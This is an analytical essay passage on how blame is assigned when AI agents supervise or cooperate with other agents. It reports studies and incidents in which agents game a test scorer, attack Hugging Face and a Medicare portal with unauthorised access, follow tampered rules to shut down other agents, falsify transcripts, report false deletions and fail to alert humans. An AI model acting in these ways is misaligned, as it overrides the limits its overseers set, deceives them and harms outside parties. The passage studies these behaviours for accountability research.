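The experiments closest to the ship's chain of command are in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

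| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user set the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI when it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants considered the human more of a cause than the AI, even when the AI had specifically ordered the crime. People may therefore blame an AI less than a human for giving the same order, although participants may also have reasoned that the human hacker could have refused.

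In another version, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model and an agentic tool that uses it, and participants saw the tool as more of a cause than the model. If the same held on the ship, people might focus on the dosing unit and overlook the AI meant to supervise it. Adding the developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of how much the user caused the harm, but not their ratings of the AI.

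Nobody in these stories has to decide what to do about a subordinate that is already doing harm. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, says that little is known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine both act autonomously. Even less seems to be known about how they divide it when one machine supervises another. A short search found no experiment that puts an AI in charge of another machine and varies whether the AI knew of the danger.

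#### The missing experiment

The dosing-unit case would suit such an experiment. Each participant would read about a single death, because someone who has already read about two others may be angrier about the third for that reason alone. The researchers would vary three things:

1. The supervisor is an AI or a ship's doctor.
2. The subordinate is the dosing unit or a nurse who keeps making the same mistake.
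3. The supervisor had no sign of the problem, skipped a check that would have revealed it, or had known about it for two days.

Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The proposed experiment has twelve versions, so at that rate it would need 768 participants. It would need more to test whether knowing about the danger adds as much to an AI's blame as to a doctor's, which is the most interesting question.

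A follow-up could keep the AI's knowledge the same and vary whether it had told the crew. If the AI's blame fell when the crew also knew, people would be spreading responsibility over everyone who could have acted. Participants should rate each party separately. If they had to divide 100 per cent, as Nguyen's jurors did, blaming the crew more would mean blaming someone else less, and they couldn't say that the AI and the crew were both fully to blame for the death on day 8.

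Existing results support different predictions. If Stuart and Kneer's finding about knowledge holds for supervisors, people should blame the AI much more when it had two days' warning. But if people look for a human to blame whenever someone is badly hurt, they might put more of the blame on the shipping company, even though the company knew nothing about the fault.

### From how people blame to who deserves it

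A shipping company or a legislator could use such results, because people may resist rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. But the results would not prove that the AI deserved the blame it received. *Who is responsible?* (2025) lists several biases that affect blame. One is hindsight bias, in which people who know how events turned out overestimate how predictable they were. It could make participants judge the death on day 1 too harshly. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers spared players who delegated, but a player who delegates to escape punishment does not seem less guilty for succeeding.

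Some philosophers tie who deserves blame more closely to how people blame. P. F. Strawson argued that holding someone responsible is largely a matter of being disposed to feel resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes towards them, and that these attitudes need no justification from outside human relationships. On this view, a settled practice of resenting machines might help to make them responsible. Stuart and Kneer similarly say that blameworthiness is "often decided in the court of public opinion", and that blaming machines could acquire moral and legal significance if it became common.

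This reply has some force, but the experiments give it too little support. About a third of Nguyen's jurors blamed the AI and the rest did not, so the results do not show a settled practice. The participants were also strangers to the victims, whereas resentment in Strawson's sense is felt by the person who was wronged.

Blame also has its own standards. People withdraw it when they learn that someone was ignorant or out of his mind, and a quick rating of a one-paragraph story allows little time for that. Stuart and Kneer also mention the philosopher Miranda Fricker's view that people blame someone to their face mainly to make them feel sorry, which would be pointless with a machine that cannot feel sorry.

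A better test of the Strawsonian reply would let participants hear the case for excusing the AI, discuss it and then rate the AI again. If well-informed people still blamed the AI, a follower of Strawson would have some reason to consider it a responsible agent. Véliz, who thinks that moral understanding requires feeling, could still argue that they were all mistaken.

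## What AI agents did when other agents caused harm

The volunteers in those experiments judged fictional machines. Researchers have also recorded how real AI agents behave when another agent makes a mistake or causes harm, first in a small laboratory test and then after an attack on a company's computers. These records can show who gave the orders, who knew what was happening and whether anyone told a human, but they can't settle whether an agent deserves blame.

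### A laboratory test with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a memory stored in files and wide freedom to run commands. Each had an owner, a person with authority over it, but also exchanged messages with other people and agents on the chat service Discord. The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not try to measure how often. Humans prompted most of what the agents did.

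In one episode, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another called Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to publish its source code so that the two could compare code. Ash correctly identified the problem but did nothing about it. Flux recovered by itself after about six minutes, so little harm resulted. Ash also had no authority over Flux, and nobody had asked it to monitor Flux. Still, the episode shows that an agent can correctly diagnose another's fault without intervening, as the AI in the dosing-unit case did between days 2 and 5. A designer who wants an agent to diagnose faults and intervene has to ask it to do both.

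Two other agents, Doug and Mira, did better. Natalie Shapira, who was not their owner, separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned Mira that Shapira was making the same series of requests to both of them to probe their systems. Mira asked the owner for guidance, accepted Doug's criticism and said it would stop.

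This is close to what the ship's passengers would have wanted from the AI. One agent noticed another's mistake and pointed it out, and a human found out. But this took some luck, because Doug had received the same request and the owner's reminder had prompted the summaries. Mira could also understand a warning, which the dosing unit can't. If Mira had been a simpler machine, Doug would have had to go to the owner itself, and we can't tell from the episode whether it would have.

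Agreement between the same two agents, Doug and Mira, was less useful in another test. A researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected this story. However, they checked it by messaging the allegedly stolen Discord account, and each took the other's agreement as further proof. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the result supports the earlier worry that one copy of a model is a poor check on another.

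#### Accusations and false reports

At least one agent publicly blamed another. Ash had promised to keep a secret that Shapira had emailed to it. When she asked it to delete the email, it found no proper way to do so and wiped its own email setup after she had approved this twice. Ash later described the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests", accusing it of credential theft for deleting Shapira's password without permission.

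Agents seem to find it easier to accuse another agent than to find out what it did. In this case, the accuser got the main fact wrong, because Shapira had requested the deletion. It also missed a better complaint, that Ash had disabled its owner's email system, which the owner then had to reinstall.

Ash also claimed to have deleted the secret, although its owner could still read the email on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues saw this kind of false report in several cases. Such reports matter for supervision because a supervising AI often learns what a subordinate has done only from the subordinate's own report. If the dosing unit had reported on day 3 that it had repaired itself, and the AI had believed it, the AI would not have known that the danger continued on day 4. Blame would then depend on whether the AI should have checked. Now that such false reports are documented,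 relying on a subordinate's claim that a problem is fixed is harder to excuse, at least for whoever designs the supervisor.

#### Responsibility left open

Shapira and colleagues leave it to others to decide who is responsible for the harms they describe. In one case, an agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but handed over the full email that contained it. They ask whether the person who requested the emails is responsible, or whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, which excludes Jarvis itself.

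Someone who tricks an agent into revealing private data is to blame for the leak, and the agent's builder can also be to blame if they were careless. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how they should share the cost, which is a question of liability.

In a harder case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow written rules that the researcher could secretly change. The researcher added a holiday on which Ash was to try to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried. Ash also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. The researcher resembles Leebig in Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, who used robots that did not know what they were doing. Unlike those robots, Ash could read that the rule required it to shut others down, but it had no settled idea of whose rules it should follow.

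Shapira and colleagues think this is a general weakness. Their agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning a representation of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each. They tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. With the same weakness, the ship's AI might detect the fault without connecting it to a duty towards the passengers, who could not press their claims on it. It would know about the fault in the engineer's sense but would not recognise its moral significance, and blame plausibly requires that recognition.

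### Whether groups of agents behave worse

A newsletter article, *AI Agents Lose Moral Compass*, reports that Anthropic compared teams of AI agents with single agents doing the same work. According to the article, the teams did better on business goals but behaved less ethically. It attributes this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to each feel less pressure to act. The article is weak evidence, especially for this explanation, because it gives no figures and does not describe the tests.

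Even if teams of agents were clearly shown to behave worse than single agents, there could be several causes. Each agent might see only part of the task and so not know enough to recognise the harm. A team might also be better at pursuing any goal it is given, including a bad one. A third possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, where an agent knows about the harm but leaves it to the others to act. An experimenter could separate the first cause from the third by giving every agent full information about the task. If the team still behaved worse than a single agent, ignorance would not be the reason.

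The distinction affects who is to blame. Agents in an uninformed team would have the same excuse as Asimov's robots, and criticism would fall on whoever divided up the work. Agents in an informed team would not have that excuse, though the team's designer might still be at fault for putting it together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 involved much larger groups of agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

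OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and exploit one specified weakness in a practice target. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be beaten that way, which the test's makers had not intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on what the investigators call a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

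The message board in the satirical story "Flibertigibbeting" has proved fairly realistic, except that the agents in the story voted to remove their coordinator.

#### Who gave the work to whom

The agent that founded the board gave its notes to another agent, PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest of the name), which had the same task but a much larger budget and so could run for longer. PHASEONE organised several projects to deceive the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted PHASEONE's assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE.

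These figures measure PHASEONE's influence on the whole board, but it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack. The search that led to the attack began with a request from the board's founder. Once the attack was under way, other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, assigned participants to particular jobs. PHASEONE gave out some work connected with the attack and seems to have lost interest when that work produced nothing useful.

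Orders from coordinators explain only some of the participation. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
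| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. But if they are even roughly right, most of the agents joined because they expected to gain something, and only a quarter because another agent had given them a job.

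The coordinators' authority was also informal, since no human had appointed them. The agents had developed their own conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. They often followed these conventions, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Some agents were surprisingly deferential to the group. One that had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own chances wrote, "We should obey collective." One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain settings, which might explain why they treated requests as instructions. The investigation did not examine this explanation.

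#### Knowing that it was wrong

The investigators searched between 10 and 30 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning for signs that the agents understood the attack was outside their task. Agents often wrote that it was outside their task, and the investigators found none that considered it permitted. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

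Neither excuse is good, because failing an impossible test would have hurt nobody, and other agents' misconduct did not mean that Hugging Face consented to being attacked. The second excuse also differs from ordinary diffusion of responsibility, since the agent took the others' participation as a reason to join in rather than to leave the matter to them.

A few agents behaved differently. One noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data, called this malicious activity, and decided not to get involved. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped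 the idea.

Wijk and colleagues think the agent that issued the veto probably took part in the attack, and its name appears to match that of the agent that first found a way in. People can also refuse to commit one wrong while committing another.

These exceptions bear on the control condition. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Yet agents running on one or two models, in much the same situation, acted differently from one another, so the models did not make participation inevitable. This alone doesn't establish choice, because a random process also gives different results. The vetoed email is better evidence, since one agent gave a moral reason and the other changed its plan in response. That would count in the second agent's favour on Dennett's test of responsiveness to reasons. It would not satisfy Véliz, who thinks an agent without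 feelings cannot act for moral reasons.

#### Why no agent told a human

The investigators also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to other agents' misconduct, or considered doing so. They found ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents told anyone outside the group. An AI system that analysed the cases gave three main reasons why they had not.

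Some agents thought reporting was not their task. This would be a poor excuse for the ship's AI, which is in charge of the patients. The excuse is slightly better for an agent instructed only to solve a puzzle, although people generally expect even bystanders to report dangers such as fires.

Others saw no way to report. One noted that there was no user to notify and merely resolved not to use the secret information it had found. The lack of a user was a real obstacle, but the agents that made this excuse didn't look for a way to report, even though agents on the board were finding unauthorised routes to many other things at the time.

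Some agents treated the message board as if it were the proper authority. One saw a private key in some logs and called there for urgent containment, but its audience was the group that had probably exposed the key.

All these reasons come from a few agents. As far as the search could tell, the others never raised the possibility, so there is no recorded reason for their silence. This suggests that the AI on the ship might have said nothing for three days simply because telling the crew never came up, and not because it weighed the passengers' lives against some other aim, as a guilty doctor might have done. If so, it would be odd to call the silence a decision, and it would be more useful to ask who should have made sure that telling the crew did come up.

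### How far to trust the record

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model was lying to them but do not rule it out.

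Given these weaknesses, the claim that almost no agents considered reporting is probably more reliable than the claim that they rarely tried to deceive people. A sympathetic reader could easily understate the agents' dishonesty, but would have less reason to overlook an attempt to warn a human, which would have reflected well on the agent. The exact number of agents that considered reporting is less certain, because at least four of the ten possible cases were false alarms.

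OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who had already published close equivalents of six of them. OpenAI requested the seventh. It supplied the data and could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgements while drafting. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

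An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its motive, either. It can include a reason that had no effect on what the agent did, or omit one that did. A search found no attempts by these agents to disguise their reasoning from the scorer, even though they took great care over how their actions would look to it. This is some evidence that they were not hiding their thoughts. But an agent can be candid and still mistaken about why it acted, as people often are.

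#### Tracing an action to an agent

Before anyone can blame a particular agent, they have to find out what it did. The investigators measured how well AI software could do this by giving it messages from the board and asking it to find who wrote them. Using the about 285 transcripts available at first, the software found who wrote 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found who wrote 6, so the first search had missed half of those that could be traced.

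Once the investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they repeated the exercise with 100 messages of all kinds. The software traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and another 6 to a likely author. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better records, which supports Srinivasan's proposal that every handover between agents should leave a log.

These are success rates for identifying who wrote a message, and the author did not necessarily cause the harm. The author may have repeated what others already knew, and an agent that never posted may have made the decisive mistake. Wijk and colleagues give no accuracy figure for identifying the agents without which the attack would have failed. Many of the 700 participants did overlapping work, so perhaps no single agent was necessary for the attack on Hugging Face to succeed.

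### What the coordinating agent could answer for

PHASEONE was only partly a supervising AI. It assigned work to other agents and received their results, but it could stop them only if they cooperated. The agents that followed it could have refused, as a few agents on the board did. The AI on the ship, by contrast, has a stop command and a dosing unit that can't refuse an order.

The record supports a stronger case against PHASEONE for the projects to cheat the test than for the attack. It planned those projects, recruited for them and devoted a large share of its assignments to them. It also contributed knowingly to the attack, in the sense that it assigned some of the work, but it does not admit in any passage the investigators quote that the attack was out of bounds. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, it was not counterfactually responsible for the attack, because it could not guarantee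 that hundreds of other agents would stay out. Most of them would probably have joined without PHASEONE.

JAN183411 and the other leading attackers were more closely involved, but their importance is also hard to measure. An AI analysis ranked eleven agents as the most important coordinators. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack then lost much of its momentum. The attack may have depended on them, but it may also have slowed because a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not discover, or because the attackers had found little of use by then.

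Another difficulty with singling out PHASEONE is that nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so their characters, if they had any, were presumably much alike. PHASEONE became a leader after it inherited another agent's notes and received a budget large enough to act on them. Another copy with the same advantages might well have done the same. This does not clear PHASEONE, since we blame human leaders even though they also owe a great deal to their circumstances. But if almost any copy would have acted this way, correcting one achieves little, and attention should move to the model and the people who trained and deployed it.

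### What the company could answer for

OpenAI did not tell any agent to attack Hugging Face. Its instructions limited each agent to a specified weakness in the practice target, and the company meant to keep the agents apart. But it chose to run the test, set the agents' budgets and provided the systems through which they found one another. It could have prevented the attack by not starting the test, so it was counterfactually responsible in a way that PHASEONE was not. On Porter's account of delegation, the attack is attributable to OpenAI even though the company neither wanted nor foresaw the attack.

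Whether OpenAI was negligent depends largely on what it knew beforehand. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system where they were already leaving messages for one another. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage of that system. The next day OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations, addressed the weakness and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July, and four days after the restart they were attacking another company.

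The restart resembles a driver who knows he has epilepsy setting off anyway, though OpenAI may have understood the danger less well than the driver did. OpenAI had evidence that its agents would break into a system they were not supposed to control, and it took steps to prevent this from happening again. It is less clear whether anyone there had read the agents' earlier messages before the restart, or had reason to expect hundreds of agents to attack an outside company together. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. If the people who approved the restart knew that, they should have expected the models to keep doing so. Otherwise, one might ask why the information had not reached them.

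The investigation can't resolve this because it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. Its findings do leave OpenAI with a great deal to explain to Hugging Face, and on Kiener's view it would owe Hugging Face an explanation even if nobody had been careless.

OpenAI could give its agents a simple way to alert a human and instruct them to use it when another agent does harm. This would remove two of the three recorded excuses for staying silent, that reporting was not the agent's task and that there was no way to do it. It might not be enough, given how few agents thought of reporting at all. To find out, the company could run a similar test inside a properly sealed system, give half of the agents the reporting channel, and count how many used it.

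## How groups decide whether to disclose a harm

If agents could alert a human, news of a harm would reach the company's own staff, who would then have to decide whether to tell the victims. The crew on the ship faces this decision on day 10. In several of the stories discussed earlier, a captain or a few officers settled the question in private. A real crew would probably argue about it and might vote, and the result can depend on how the question is worded and how the votes are counted.

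### Reasons to tell and reasons to keep quiet

The bereaved families have a claim to know what happened. If nobody tells them, they will still form some belief about why the person died, and it will probably be false. A widower might blame himself for sending his wife to the medical bay, and the crew could free him of that guilt in a few sentences.

Telling people can also prevent further harm, even with the unit switched off. Passengers who survived a wrong dose may need treatment. The manufacturer may have sold the same unit to fifty other ships, whose crews know no more than this crew did on day 1. This is the most urgent reason to speak, but it only requires the crew to tell the survivors, the manufacturer and a safety authority, not the families of the dead.

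Trust is a less straightforward reason to disclose. Passengers take medicine from a machine they cannot inspect because they assume somebody would tell them if it went wrong. A cover-up damages this trust only if it comes out, so a crew sure of keeping the secret might think silence would preserve trust. But a whole crew is unlikely to keep quiet about three deaths for long, and even if it did, the passengers would be trusting people who did not deserve it.

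Fear of panic is a weaker reason to stay silent once the unit is off. It might justify waiting a few hours while the crew arranges to measure doses by hand, but no longer.

The truth can help the families even though, as some of the crew might say, nothing can bring the dead back. The families can't claim compensation for a wrong they have never heard of. They could also lose evidence if the crew delays, since a pathologist can't examine a body after a cremation.

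Unfair blame is a better reason for silence. News reports might not distinguish between the three deaths, although the crew could have prevented only the last. A crew member who argued for stopping the unit at once could lose her career, just like the people who overruled her. Oexl's experiment, in which people punished intermediaries who had no fair option, suggests that this fear is realistic. But silence doesn't make blame fairer, because it also protects the crew members who deserve blame, and perhaps a manufacturer that deserves more. An account of who knew what, and when, would protect the innocent better, but the people with the most to fear from it are the worst placed to judge whether to publish it.

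### How the question favours an answer

The crew could ask "Should we tell the passengers?" or "May we keep this from them?" The questions differ in which choice has to be justified. With the first, someone has to make the case for telling, and the passengers hear nothing if the crew isn't convinced. With the second, someone has to make the case for secrecy, so the crew has to tell the passengers if it can't agree.

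When a vote is tied, the outcome can depend on how the motion is worded. Suppose that four officers meet, two of them want to tell the passengers about the deaths and two do not, and a motion needs a majority to pass. A motion to tell the passengers fails, so the crew stays silent. If the same officers, with the same views, vote instead on a motion to keep the deaths secret, that motion also fails and the crew must tell the passengers.

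Each wording favors one answer. "May we keep this from them?" assumes that passengers are entitled to the truth unless the crew can justify withholding it, which an officer worried about panic might dispute. For a death on board, this is the better assumption, because the facts matter more to the family than to the crew, and the crew has an interest in hiding them. It would be a poor assumption for minor faults, because passengers who heard an announcement about every blocked nozzle would soon start ignoring announcements.

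Silence is the default however a group phrases the question of whether to disclose a harm, because people do not know about the harm until someone tells them. A crew that agrees to tell the passengers but spends a week drafting the announcement has kept the secret for a week. A deadline might therefore help more than a well-phrased question. For example, the crew could resolve to tell the passengers by noon the next day unless it has found a sufficient reason not to.

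### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose instead that three officers decide for the crew. They agree to tell the passengers only if the AI was at fault and some passengers are still at risk.

| Officer | Was the AI at fault? | Are passengers still at risk? | Should the crew tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Purser | No | Yes | No |
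| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer applies the agreed rule correctly, yet the majority's answers break it. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. The passengers learn the truth if the officers vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, but not if they vote directly on whether to tell them. A chair who knew the officers' opinions could get either outcome by choosing what to put to the vote.

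The officers' rule is also a bad one because the crew should warn passengers who are still at risk, no matter who was at fault. If the rule joined its conditions with "or" instead of "and", all three officers would favour disclosure and the contradiction would disappear, although a different set of opinions could bring it back. A group that agrees to disclose a harm only if a long list of conditions is met makes silence likely before it has looked at the facts.

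Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can have a mind of its own, in a modest sense. To keep its decisions consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. An outsider then can't work out the group's view on a question just by asking each member about it. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can be responsible for what it does, over and above its members. One can accept the arithmetic but doubt this conclusion, because the crew's "view" may be only the product of the counting method the captain chose.

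Pettit uses a more extreme version to argue that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. This version could arise on the ship if the officers agreed that they may keep the deaths secret only when three conditions hold.

| Officer | Is everyone now safe? | Is the truth useless to the families? | Would the news cause panic? | May the crew keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
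| Captain | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Purser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three officers vote on each condition separately, each condition passes two to one, so the crew keeps the secret even though every officer thinks it should not. If a family complained later, all three officers would say, truthfully, that they had been against keeping the secret.

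### Who answers for the vote

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss this as Pettit's "problem of no hands" and think he reached his conclusion too quickly. They set out their own account more fully in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018). A person is responsible for an outcome, or for one feature of it, if she meets three requirements:

1. She can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
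2. What she did was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, which Porter and colleagues also use.
3. She had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

This requires less than the counterfactual definition, which would excuse nearly everyone here. Jiang and Naumov point out that a single voter in a discursive dilemma can almost never guarantee that the group avoids a particular result.

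The three officers are not innocent by Braham and van Hees's standard. The captain voted that the truth was useless to the families. If he had voted the other way, that condition would have failed by two votes to one and the crew would have had to tell the families. Each of the other officers could have changed the result in the same way. Pettit reaches a different verdict because he rules out voting against one's honest opinion, whereas Braham and van Hees consider it a reasonable and morally defensible alternative.

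None of the three officers had to misstate a fact to do the right thing, and it would be uncomfortable to require that of them. Once the result was clear, any of them could have pointed out that everyone present opposed it and asked for another vote. Having opposed the result is therefore a weak excuse for an officer who watched the count and did not object.

A gap can also come from an honest mistake. Suppose each officer has good reason to believe the shipping company has already written to the families, but it has not. Then nobody tells the families, and nobody is responsible under this definition. Braham and van Hees think such cases are rare in committees but are less confident about groups that decide more loosely.

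Their main result is a trade-off between gaps and *fragmentation*, which occurs when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. They prove that a method of deciding can exclude both only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a plain vote on whether to tell the passengers, but it does apply if the crew has a further option, such as telling only the families of the dead.

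Suppose the captain votes to tell nobody, the engineer to tell only the families and the purser to tell everyone. The captain's vote breaks the tie, so nobody is told. The captain is responsible for every feature of this outcome. The engineer is responsible for the surviving passengers' ignorance, because her vote helped to produce the tie and she could have voted to tell everyone. She is not responsible for the families' ignorance, as long as a vote to tell everyone would have been no more likely than her actual vote to prevent it. The purser is responsible for the trivial fact that the crew treated the families and the surviving passengers alike.

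This may seem harsh on the engineer if she sincerely thought that telling only the families was kindest. Braham and van Hees find the same difficulty in the 2000 American presidential election. Ralph Nader's supporters in Florida and New Hampshire could have made George W. Bush less likely to win by voting for Al Gore. They therefore share responsibility for Bush's victory, although most of them were far from him politically.

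Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps. A gap lets culpable people escape responsibility, and when somebody is always responsible, somebody always has a reason to prevent the harm from recurring. They dismiss dictatorship fairly quickly because it concentrates power and is impractical in most of social life. It is more plausible on a ship, where the captain usually has the final word, and the families would then know whom to hold responsible for the silence. But this captain is one of the people who left the unit running until day 9, so the crew would be giving the decision to someone with a strong motive to hide the deaths. Fragmented responsibility seems the smaller problem, provided the crew records who voted for what.

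### What hospitals found when they admitted errors

Hospitals face this decision far more often than ships do, and some legal systems no longer leave it to the staff. NHS hospitals in England have had a statutory duty of candour since 2014. When an unexpected incident in someone's care causes death or significant harm, the hospital must tell the patient or the family as soon as is reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of all the facts it knows, explain what further enquiries it will make, apologise, and follow up in writing. The duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault, so under a similar duty the ship's officers could not have made disclosure depend on whether the AI was guilty.

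English law also reduces the fear of apologising, because an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Failing to tell the patient is a criminal offence, although the penalty can be small. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined a Plymouth hospital trust £1,600 plus costs.

Hospital managers have long worried that disclosing injuries to patients would bring more lawsuits. In *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients*, Studdert and colleagues (2007) gave a good reason for this worry. Most injured patients never sue, so telling all of them what happened could prompt more new claims than it prevents. Their model predicted that disclosure would probably increase litigation.

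The University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors and offer compensation without waiting for a court order. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the hospitals' liability claims and costs before and after the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
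| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim, in years | 1.36 | 0.95 |

The programme may account for only part of the improvement, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals (Kachalia and others, 2018) is better evidence because it compared them with similar hospitals that had no such programme. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results do not refute Studdert's argument about disclosure alone, because the hospitals also offered money.

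The evidence on trust is less direct. Mazor and colleagues (2004), in *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors*, asked people to imagine an error followed by a full or an evasive explanation. A full explanation increased their trust and made them less inclined to change doctors, but reduced their wish to consult a lawyer only in some circumstances. People who have actually lost a relative may react less calmly than people imagining such a loss.

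A shipping company could reasonably conclude that disclosing a harm and paying fair compensation is unlikely to ruin it. But the number of claims is a poor measure of whether the families did well. Fewer lawsuits could mean that they were satisfied, or that they accepted less than a court would have awarded them.

### How AI companies disclosed harm by their own agents

AI companies had no comparable duty in Australia in 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

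| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
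| 24 September | The public learns of it |

The delay between the breach and the email had two parts. For about 54 days, as far as the published record shows, OpenAI's staff did not know what the agent had done. They found out by searching the records of billions of test and training runs. For the next 29 days they knew but did not tell the agency. Only the second period involved a decision about disclosure, although one can also criticise the company for not watching its agent more closely in June.

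OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). That reason has some merit, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time and perhaps made it slower to react to the next warning. But the agency could check its own server faster than OpenAI could from old records. The agency took five days to confirm the vulnerability, including a day and a half before anyone noticed the email.

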